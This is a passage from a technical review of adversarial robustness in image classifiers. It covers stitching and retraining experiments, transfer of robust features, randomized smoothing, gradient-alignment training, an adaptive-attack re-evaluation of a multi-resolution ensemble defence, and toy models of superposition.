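With T trained on clean images, every combination was at least as accurate on clean images as the less accurate of the two original networks.

The last row of the table is a control in which the front and back come from the same network, so they fit together perfectly if T leaves the activations unchanged. But training T on clean images raised clean accuracy at almost every cutting point and sharply reduced robustness at many of them, and starting T as the identity map made little difference. So when two different robust networks lose robustness in the same way, their features may still be perfectly compatible, and the loss may come from how T combines them. Training T adversarially largely removes this problem, and two robust networks then fit together at every cutting point.

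Robust and standard networks mostly don't work together, even when the map between them is adversarially trained. When Balogh and Jelasity trained the map T only on attacked images, it often made the network assign most images to a single class, which guarantees about 10% robust accuracy. Mixing in an equal share of clean images restored most of the clean accuracy, but robustness disappeared.

### What a successful join can prove

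A map trained to do a task may succeed for reasons unrelated to shared features. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by joining layers of a single network to each other. A layer should match itself better than any other layer, but task loss matching picked the right layer only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 networks and 24% of the time in small vision transformers, while direct matching picked it every time. The trained maps often produced activations unlike any that the back network normally receives, but the network still assigned them to the correct class.

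In a more extreme example, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (*Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, 2025) successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet. The high clean accuracy of stitched robust and standard networks is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of network share features.

A failed join is more informative, provided that the training of T worked. The same adversarial procedure succeeded on pairs of robust networks at every cutting point, so the failures between robust and standard networks probably reflect a real mismatch rather than a failure to train T.

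A plausible explanation for the exception near the output is that, by that depth, both kinds of network have sorted their activations into clusters, roughly one per class, so the remaining layers only have to tell ten clusters apart. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by joining a CIFAR-10 front to a back trained on SVHN house numbers. With T trained on CIFAR-10, the last few layers still worked on CIFAR-10 images, even though they had been trained only on house numbers. A robust front can therefore keep its robustness when joined to the end of a standard network, even if the two networks share no robust features.

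*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a stricter test. It uses images made by inverting the front from random noise, as Nanda and colleagues did, and trains T so that the stitched network responds to these images as the complete network g does. If g also classifies the inverted image of a cat as a cat, T learns much the same map as it would from photographs. If g responds to the image as noise, T learns the wrong map, and the stitched network's predictions differ from g's on ordinary test images.

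This version showed a mismatch between robust and standard networks that ordinary stitching had missed, while pairs of robust networks were the most alike. Ordinary stitching also clearly failed when the front part of one network had learned to classify images by a single coloured pixel that gave away the class. It rated that part's deep layers as very similar to those of a normal network, but under the stricter test the similarity fell to chance.

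### Retraining early or late layers

Retraining gives the layers more freedom to adapt than an affine map does. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, reset some to random weights and retrained them with the rest frozen. On CIFAR-10, they found that a network was robust if and only if its early layers had gone through adversarial training. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy. Adversarially retraining only the late modules of a standard network didn't make it robust.

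They also moved the boundary through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer made the largest single difference, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers.

Retraining only the later layers fails, which suggests that the damage happens early. In a ResNet-50, attacked and clean images already produced different activations after the first block. After the fourth block, the two sets of activations hardly overlapped in a two-dimensional projection. Later layers then receive inputs that they can't classify consistently, even when they are trained on them.

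On ImageNet, the middle modules mattered for robustness too. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the early modules of a ResNet-50 have too few parameters to provide robustness by themselves. This part of the study used only one architecture and a one-step attack during training, so it is uncertain exactly which modules provide robustness.

Adversarially retraining the early modules below frozen standard ones gave robustness. This seems to conflict with the stitching experiments, where joining an existing robust front to a standard back at an early layer did not. A standard network's later layers can evidently support robust classification if the early layers learn to produce activations that suit them, as they could in the retraining experiment. An affine map isn't enough to adapt a front that learned to work with different later layers.

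### Clean training above frozen robust layers

If robust features were enough to make a network robust, it should stay robust when the layers above them are trained on clean images. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* that this works for the last layers, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that it fails completely. Both experiments used CIFAR-10, reset the upper layers to random weights and then retrained them.

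| | Shafahi and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-32-10, in 17 blocks | ResNet-34, with 31 convolutional layers |
| Smallest part retrained | Final normalisation and linear classifier | Last three convolutional layers and classifier |
| Largest part retrained | Whole network | Layer 9 onwards |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.1, then 0.01 for the last ten epochs |
| Length of training | 20,000 steps | 50 epochs |
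| Attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, budget of 1 |
| Robust accuracy before retraining | 45.8% | About 42% |
| Robust accuracy afterwards | Slightly higher for the smallest part, then a sudden drop as more blocks were retrained | 0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how many layers each team retrained. Allen-Zhu and Li always retrained several convolutional layers, and their networks lost robustness. Shafahi and colleagues saw the same loss once they retrained enough blocks, and their networks stayed robust only when they retrained just the last blocks.

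But the smallest case in one experiment is close in size to the cases that kept their robustness in the other, so the training recipe probably matters too. Both experiments trained for about the same length of time if Shafahi and colleagues used batches of 128 images, as they did elsewhere in the paper, but their learning rate was up to 100 times lower. At such a low rate, training may end while the new layers still rely mainly on the strongest signals. Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel analysis found that networks learn these signals first and that the signals tend to be robust. Training for longer or at a higher rate would then add the fragile ones, much as feature purification theory predicts for any layer trained on clean images. This is a guess, since neither experiment varied the learning rate.

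The attacks may also explain some of the difference. Shafahi and colleagues used 20-step PGD to measure the effect of retraining each block, but another of their experiments shows that PGD can overstate robustness. They froze a standard ImageNet network and trained up to five hidden layers on its representation to classify CIFAR-100 images. With five layers, the network's robust accuracy was 6.61% under PGD but zero under the Carlini–Wagner loss, which suggests that the network was overconfident. Siddiqui and Breuel also relied on PGD when they reported that robustness survived clean retraining of late modules. They trained for 300 epochs, long enough for overconfidence to be a concern.

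Robust features did better in the same test. When hidden layers were added on top of an adversarially trained ImageNet network, robustness did not fall as their number grew, even under the Carlini–Wagner loss. So the number of newly trained layers can't alone determine robustness. How much of the robust network remains below them also matters. This test kept everything except the classifier, whereas retraining convolutional blocks removes part of the robust processing.

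### Reusing robust features for other tasks

Researchers can also reuse a frozen representation for a new task. They keep every layer except the classifier and train a new linear classifier on clean images from another data set. The table gives results from Shafahi and colleagues, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 in the first two rows and 5/255 in the others.

| Frozen network | New task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner loss |
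|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, robust | CIFAR-10 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 17.43% |
| ImageNet, standard | CIFAR-10 | 90.49% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 26.01% |
| ImageNet, standard | CIFAR-100 | 72.84% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-100 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 18.34% |

Some robustness carries over to a new task without training on attacked images from that task. Adversarially training the same architecture directly on the new task gave 53.11% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100. The frozen features gave roughly half that.

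Shafahi and colleagues then let the whole network adapt to the new task, with a penalty for moving its representation away from the robust network's. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a very weak penalty gave 89.07% accuracy on clean images and 0.61% under PGD attack. With a stronger penalty, the network reached 79.35% on clean images and 17.61% under PGD, making it as robust as the frozen network and 7 points more accurate on clean images. Robustness on the new task depended on keeping the representation close to the original, but not every weight had to stay the same.

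Robust features can also be useful without an attack. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the clean accuracy of robust and standard ImageNet networks on 12 new classification tasks. The table shows results for five of the tasks, first with a new linear classifier on frozen features and then with the whole network retrained.

| New task | Frozen, robust | Frozen, standard | Retrained, robust | Retrained, standard |
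|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Aircraft models | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |
| Caltech-101 objects | 92.54% | 90.01% | 95.67% | 94.85% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 92.08% | 91.92% | 94.36% | 94.43% |

The robust networks did at least slightly better on all 12 tasks with frozen features, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Adversarial training therefore discards some information but can make the rest easier for a linear classifier to use.

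The large gains on CIFAR may not be typical. The best L2 training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every data set to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, robust features helped on all the tasks in much the same way as on CIFAR. Presumably, robust features help most on images without fine detail because they don't depend on it.

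The size of the advantage also depends on the setup. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues got slightly better clean accuracy from the standard ImageNet network than from the robust one. Their standard network also scored 9 points higher than Salman and colleagues' standard network. The two teams used different norms and training recipes, and Salman and colleagues chose the best training budget for each task.

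### How later layers can misuse robust features

Retraining even just the final classifier can reduce robustness. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, noted that the evidence that retraining preserves robustness was narrow, and repeated the test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a wider range of robust networks. They froze everything except the linear classifier and retrained that from scratch on clean images. Clean accuracy could rise noticeably, but robust accuracy then fell by more. Klabunde and colleagues' retrained classifiers also lost some robustness. Carletti and colleagues conclude that a robust network's representation keeps information that its original classifier ignores, and that different combinations of the same features differ in robustness.

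Such a loss is possible even if every unit in the representation is robust. Suppose one unit has a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a second has means of +0.9 and −0.9. Both contain exactly the same random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift each unit by up to 0.2 in either direction. Used alone, the first unit classifies 84% of images correctly when they are clean and 79% under attack, and the second classifies 82% and 76%.

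Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the noise and leaves +0.1 or −0.1, which identifies the class every time, so clean training favours this difference. But an attacker who can shift each unit by 0.2 can lower one and raise the other, which changes the difference by 0.4 and reverses its sign on every image. The classifier therefore has perfect clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, even though both of its features are robust. An affine map inserted into a robust network can combine features in the same way, which would explain why training one on clean images does so much damage.

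Robust features are therefore not enough to make a network robust. The early and middle layers have to provide signals that survive an attack, since training later layers on top of early and middle layers that had standard training has not recovered much robustness. The later layers then have to combine those signals without amplifying the disturbances that remain. Clean training sometimes achieves this, especially in the last layer or two, but not reliably. Adversarial training penalises fragile combinations in every layer, so its success can't be credited entirely to the features it provides.

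## Networks made robust without adversarial training

Adversarial training changes both a network's features and how later layers combine them. Traits that adversarially trained networks share may therefore come from the training method rather than from robustness itself. One test is whether networks made robust in other ways rely on the same features. If they do, robustness probably requires those features; otherwise, there is more than one way for a network to be robust.

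A convincing test needs a network that stays robust under a strong attack, and it needs to compare that network's features directly with those of an adversarially trained one. Researchers have more often looked for outward properties that adversarially trained networks have and standard ones lack.

### Recognisable gradients and invertible representations

The gradient of the "dog" score with respect to the input shows which way to change each colour value to raise the score. In a standard network this gradient looks like noise, and following it for many steps gives a grainy version of the original picture. In an adversarially trained network, the same procedure produces something that looks like a dog. Researchers call gradients that do this perceptually aligned. The dog becomes visible only when the total change is far larger than a normal attack budget.

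Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the term "perceptually-aligned gradients" covers several phenomena. It can mean that the gradient at an ordinary photograph highlights the relevant parts of the picture, or that repeated steps along the gradient can generate new pictures.

Another sign that a network uses robust features is that its representations can be inverted into recognisable images. Inversion, which was also used to make the robustified data set, alters a starting image until its representation matches that of a target image. The result resembles the target if the network was adversarially trained, but often still looks like the starting image if the network is standard.

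*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* reports that this difference remained when the researchers limited how much the image could change. In the standard network, a small change was enough to bring the representation close to the target's. In the adversarially trained network, this took a change much larger than the perturbations it had trained on. Even under a tight limit, parts of the target became visible. Maximising a single unit also gave a recognisable pattern in an adversarially trained network, but in a standard network it mostly gave patterns that people couldn't interpret.

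Feather and colleagues found a similar effect in sound. They inverted networks trained to recognise spoken words and asked people to identify the words in the resulting sounds. Adversarial training on the sound waveform made the words easier to recognise in four of five cases, but random perturbations of the same size didn't give the same benefit.

These signs show that a network responds to patterns people can see, but they don't show that two networks respond to the same patterns. A network that detected only dogs' ears and one that detected only their tails could both have recognisable gradients.

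### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big].$$

Here f is the base network, usually trained on noisy images, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A small shift of the image hardly changes the range of noisy copies, so the average can't change abruptly. This makes it possible to prove that a prediction is robust. If the smoothed network gives its top class a probability of p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

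$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 80% and 10%, R is about 0.53. Nobody can calculate the average exactly, so in practice the guarantee comes from a sample of noisy copies and holds with high probability. Unlike a measured robust accuracy, it doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks that someone happened to try.

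Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, applied randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 to an ImageNet ResNet-50. They altered photographs to raise the score of a chosen class, allowing an L2 change of up to 40 and averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The altered photographs looked like the chosen class, as they did for an adversarially trained network but not for a standard one. Pictures generated from a random blur were also recognisable but often incoherent. For example, one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. The procedure tended to produce one whole object when more noise was used, and it scattered parts of the object across the picture when less was used.

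Kaur and colleagues judged these images by eye. The images may look meaningful partly because the gradient of a smoothed network is an average of many gradients, and averaging alone can remove visual noise. Training on noisy images may also contribute. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment objective from the loss on such images, which would help explain why the gradients look meaningful.

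The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed gives a reason to expect some overlap in features. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every input value reduces how often the sign of the single strong value matches the label from 95% to 81%. The average of the 900 weak values still matches it 98% of the time, because the noise largely cancels out. Noise therefore makes the weak values more reliable than the strong one, as does an L2 attacker with a budget of 1.5, whereas an L-infinity attacker makes the strong value more reliable. Smoothing should thus resemble L2 adversarial training more than L-infinity adversarial training, and a comparison of features would have to take the norm into account.

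### Gradient penalties and the off-manifold account

A more direct way to make a network stable is to penalise large input gradients during training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2\Big].$$

If an attacker can only move an input a very small L2 distance ε, the output changes by at most ε times the length of its gradient with respect to the input. Training a network to have shorter gradients therefore limits the damage. Srinivas and colleagues compared networks trained this way with smoothed and adversarially trained ones, and offered one explanation for why all three have recognisable gradients.

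Most combinations of pixels look like noise. Plausible images form a much smaller set, which researchers call the data manifold. A few directions of change from a photograph lead to other plausible images, and the rest lead off the manifold. The gradient g at that photograph therefore has a part that points along the manifold and a part, g_off, that points away from it.

Under a small random change u, the output changes by about g·u. If the noise has variance s² in every direction, the average squared change is s²‖g‖². The off-manifold part of the noise alone causes an average squared change of s²‖g_off‖². The ratio of the two is

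$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

A network is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient points mostly along the manifold, towards other plausible images. A gradient wouldn't point this way by chance, because if the manifold had 100 dimensions around a CIFAR-10 image, about 97% of the squared length of a random direction would be off-manifold.

The penalty applies equally in all directions. Because the training images lie on the manifold, a network needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart, but sensitivity in other directions doesn't reduce the classification loss. Training can therefore remove sensitivity in those directions without increasing that loss.

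Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To score the gradients, they compared them with gradients from a diffusion model, using a similarity measure that matches human judgements well. As they strengthened the penalty, the smoothing or the adversarial training, the networks went through the same three stages:

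- With weak regularisation, the networks were accurate but still sensitive to off-manifold noise, and their gradients looked like noise.
- At intermediate strength, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. The gradients were most recognisable in this range.
- With very strong regularisation, the networks became insensitive along the manifold too. Accuracy fell steeply and the gradients became less recognisable.

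Another experiment added a letter "A", unrelated to the label, to images of handwritten digits. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. Robust networks seem to be insensitive to many changes that produce another plausible image but don't matter for the label.

The three methods follow the same course, which is good evidence that they share an effect on gradients. It is weaker evidence about resistance to attack, because these experiments measured the response to random noise. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the worst small perturbation changes a linear output about 55 times as much as a typical random one of the same length, so a network could become much more robust to random noise and still fail under attack.

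The account also leaves out part of what adversarial training does. Removing off-manifold sensitivity should not reduce clean accuracy, yet adversarial training usually lowers it by several points, and the relabelling experiments found that perturbations within ordinary budgets carry useful information about the classes. Adversarial training at those budgets probably removes off-manifold sensitivity and also stops the network from using some fragile but informative patterns.

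### Training for recognisable gradients

If recognisable gradients were only a by-product of robustness, producing them directly might not make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried this by adding a term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\;g(x,t)\big)\Big].$$

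For each class t, the term penalises the angle between the gradient of the network's score and a target direction g(x,t). Unlike the usual gradient penalty, it ignores the gradient's length. The network never trains on perturbed images.

Nobody knows the ideal target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest is the direction from the training image to an arbitrary image of the target class. Others point to the average image of the class or to the most similar image in a sample from it. The most elaborate substitute comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to make an image more typical of a class. They confirmed by eye that the networks' gradients became recognisable, then attacked the networks with AutoAttack. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results.

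| Architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| | Aligned with class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| | Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| | Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
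| | Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Vision transformer | Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| | Aligned with class averages | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| | Aligned with a diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| | Adversarial, L2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| | Adversarial, L-infinity | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

Aligning the gradients gives substantial robustness, especially under the L2 norm. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images, the diffusion-based version beat adversarial training in both clean accuracy (74.79% against 54.90%) and robust accuracy at 4/255 (43.53% against 28.30%). Adversarial training does badly in these settings. Vision transformers need a lot of data, and Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer did far better on CIFAR-10 than any network in the table.

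The two-Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed suggests why pointing the gradient at one arbitrary picture helps. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w. If one class has mean μ and the other −μ, an L2 perturbation of size w·μ/‖w‖₂ cancels the average signal. This size is largest when w points in the same direction as μ, from one class average to the other. Aligning the gradient with class averages would therefore give the linear classifier that is hardest to attack by this measure.

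In the earlier example, the class means were ±1 in a coarse direction and ±0.2 in a fine one. The aligned classifier has weights of 1 and 0.2. Cancelling its signal takes an L2 budget of 1.02, compared with 0.25 for the standard classifier, but its clean accuracy is 85% rather than 98.7%. Adversarial training pushes the weights towards those of the aligned classifier as the perturbation budget grows. In this model, the two methods therefore work through the same features and reweight them in the same way.

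Under the L-infinity norm, however, the aligned classifier's signal cancels at a budget of 0.87, while a classifier that used only the coarse direction would keep its signal until the budget reached 1. This fits the weaker L-infinity results in the table, which Ganz and colleagues attribute to the Euclidean geometry of their alignment term.

A larger λ also made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% at 8/255, and from 57.41% to 62.66% under the L2 attack. Adversarial training alone evidently hadn't captured all the benefit of better-aligned gradients.

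These networks were trained to have recognisable gradients, so the gradients aren't independent evidence of a mechanism shared with adversarial training. The networks' robustness is more informative, because it suggests that recognisable gradients help make a network robust. However, AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of an unusual defence.

### Recognisable gradients with little robustness

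Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a network will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes people can interpret. They built a classifier to support this idea, and for a time it looked like a strong alternative to adversarial training. It combines three techniques:

- The network receives each image at several resolutions at once. For CIFAR-10 these are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour.
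- Separate linear classifiers make predictions from several intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves earlier layers seeing the original class.
- A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then each class's highest score from that class's scores. Finally, it gives every class its third-highest remaining score (or the median, in some versions), so one badly fooled layer can't decide the outcome.

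Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their classifiers, trained without adversarial training, reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Attacks on the classifiers produced recognisable images of the target class, even when the attack started from a blank image.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the classifier with the released code and adapted their attacks to its design. They averaged the gradient over the random changes to the input. They also computed attacks on a copy that replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, then tested the resulting images on the real classifier. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255. Each attack listed below PGD builds on the one above it.

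| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with another of similar design lowered accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 10% and 1% respectively, so little robustness is left on CIFAR-10, but some remains on CIFAR-100.

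An early version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the total change could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version.

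Fort also argues that correctly limited attacks on strong versions of the classifier often change images in ways that match human perception. If people also see the attacked image as the new class, the network hasn't really made an error. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful perturbations were interpretable and others weren't. In Bartoldson and colleagues' small study, people still recognised about 90% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at this budget, so changes that alter what people see are unlikely to explain an accuracy of 11%.

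Recognisable gradients are therefore not proof of robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients but low robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that even attacks on ordinary pretrained classifiers look recognisable when the perturbation is a sum of patterns at different resolutions. The gradient of a classifier that receives its input at several resolutions is partly such a sum, so the recognisable images may be due as much to how the perturbation is constructed as to the features the network has learned.

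### Features that each respond to one concept

Units that respond to a single concept might also make a network more robust. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of getting such units. Non-negative contrastive learning trains a network without labels and forbids negative activations, which leaves most units inactive on any one image. A sparse autoencoder converts an already trained network's representation into a new set of units, only a few of which are active at a time.

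When 90% of the training labels for 100 ImageNet classes were replaced with wrong ones, linear classifiers reached 34.4% accuracy on ordinary contrastive features, 45.9% on the autoencoder's features, and 48.1% on the non-negative ones. With correct labels, all three were between 66% and 67%. The single-concept features also held up better when the test images contained random noise or were sketches or stylised pictures.

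None of these tests used an adversarial attack, and Zhang and colleagues' small theoretical model shows why random noise is a poor substitute. In the model, an image contains two concepts with strengths x₁ and x₂, and the label indicates whether x₁ is larger. A pure feature measures x₁ alone, while a mixed one measures x₁ − x₂. The pure feature provably separates the classes better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

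The mixed feature is slightly less robust than the pure one against an attacker with an L-infinity budget, but clearly more robust against one with an L2 budget. The class averages are 0.406 apart for the pure feature and 0.748 apart for the mixed one. Under an L-infinity budget, an attacker can shift the mixed feature twice as far as the pure one, so the averages meet at a budget of 0.19 for the mixed feature and 0.20 for the pure one. Under an L2 budget, the attacker can shift the mixed feature only 1.41 times as far, so its averages don't meet until 0.26.

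### Front ends modelled on the visual cortex

Another approach changes the architecture. VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the start of a convolutional network with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area that processes signals from the eyes. The model consists of Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes of a particular angle and width, followed by random noise that imitates the variability of real neurons. Training adjusts only the layers after this fixed model.

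Feather and colleagues tested a version built on AlexNet alongside another AlexNet modified to reduce aliasing, the spurious patterns that appear when a network shrinks an image or a layer's output without first blurring it. This second network has no model of the brain and wasn't trained on attacked images. Both networks resisted adversarial perturbations better than the standard AlexNet, and to about the same degree.

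When Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the inverted images into 16 categories, people recognised those from the anti-aliased network much more often than those from the network with the cortical front end. Most of the improvement was in images made from intermediate layers, and images made from the last layers remained hard to recognise. Adversarial training, by contrast, clearly improved recognition of images made from late layers.

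Across 26 vision networks, robustness correlated at 0.73 with the recognisability of images made from the last layer. Most of this correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and all the others. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about the adversarial training procedure, rather than robustness itself, makes the images recognisable.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends partly on how robust the modified networks were. Networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization can resist very small perturbations without having more robust features. If the same is true of networks with the cortical front end, a lack of recognisable inverted images would be weak evidence about networks that withstand larger attacks. Comparing two networks of about equal robustness avoids much of this problem, though it can't show what would happen at higher levels of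 robustness.

### How a representation changes during a video

Adversarially trained networks also differ from others in how their representations change over time. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured this in a wide range of networks. They showed each network a video one frame at a time and recorded the representation x_t of each frame. They then calculated the angle between successive changes:

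$$v_t=x_t-x_{t-1},\qquad c_t=\arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right).$$

The average angle is the curvature of the video's path through the representation. (It is unrelated to the curvature of the loss.) A white dot that moves one pixel per frame across a black screen has a curvature of 120° in pixel space, because each step switches off the pixel that the previous step switched on. In a representation that recorded only the dot's position, the path would be a straight line, with a curvature of zero. Earlier research found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixel space.

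All the adversarially trained object-recognition networks had straighter representations than their standard counterparts, and most of these representations were straighter than the pixels. Standard networks' representations were usually more curved than the pixels. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with straighter representations were also more accurate under one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

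Networks made robust in other ways didn't follow this pattern. In a VOneNet, the path became straighter through the fixed filters and then much more curved where the model adds noise. Setting the noise to zero reduced the curvature in later layers, but curvature still increased after the front end. Anti-aliased networks and networks designed to withstand blur and other corruptions did not straighten the videos as adversarially trained networks did. Harrington and colleagues conclude that straightening comes from adversarial training and not from robustness in general, a conclusion similar to that of Feather and colleagues. Straightening also depends on the task. Networks that label every pixel of an image need to follow each movement closely, and adversarial training had only a slight effect on them.

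Low curvature may be weak evidence of which features a network uses. If a representation barely changes between frames except for independent random jitter, each jump away from the typical value tends to reverse in the next frame, and the average angle is close to 120°, as with the moving dot. Anything that reduces a network's response to incidental changes between frames should therefore straighten its path, whichever features remain. This would also explain why the noise in VOneNet has such a large effect.

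### From shared signs to shared features

Feather and colleagues compared features more directly by measuring how often other networks recognised the images made from each network. Adversarial training improved this recognition. Anti-aliasing did too, but only for images from intermediate layers, which were recognised more often than those from the standard AlexNet or the network with the cortical front end. These two quite different methods therefore both seem to remove some of the peculiarities of a standard network. But the scores are averages over all the other networks, so they don't show whether the anti-aliased network has more in common with adversarially trained networks than with standard ones.

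The evidence for the other methods is less direct. Kaur and colleagues compared generated images, Ganz and colleagues compared generated images and accuracy under attack, and Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients and responses to noise. Their results make it plausible that networks made robust by smoothing, gradient penalties or gradient alignment share features with adversarially trained networks, but the networks could produce all these results while relying on different parts of the same objects.

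The shared-invariance test of Nanda and colleagues would be a good way to compare a smoothed or gradient-aligned network with an adversarially trained one. The two networks would need to be similarly robust under the same norm, as confirmed by attacks designed for each. Complete agreement would be too high a standard, since even networks trained by different variants of adversarial training mostly scored around 0.5. If a smoothed network scored 0.5, it would be about as similar to the adversarially trained one as those variants are to each other.

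## Interference between overlapping features

A network's robustness may depend on how it arranges its features as well as on which features it uses. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the network may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too.

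"Feature" here means a direction in a layer, not a pattern in the data. When features overlap, an attacker can change many unrelated ones slightly so that their interference adds up in the feature being targeted. On this account, a feature can be fragile because it overlaps with others in the layer, even if the pattern it responds to would survive the attack.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a long list of features through a narrow layer and then recover the list. Each entry xᵢ of the input is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

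$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b),$$

where h has fewer entries than x, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which determines how much feature j shows up when the network reads out feature i.

The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature. Without the ReLU, it behaves like

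$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as those features overlap more. A linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

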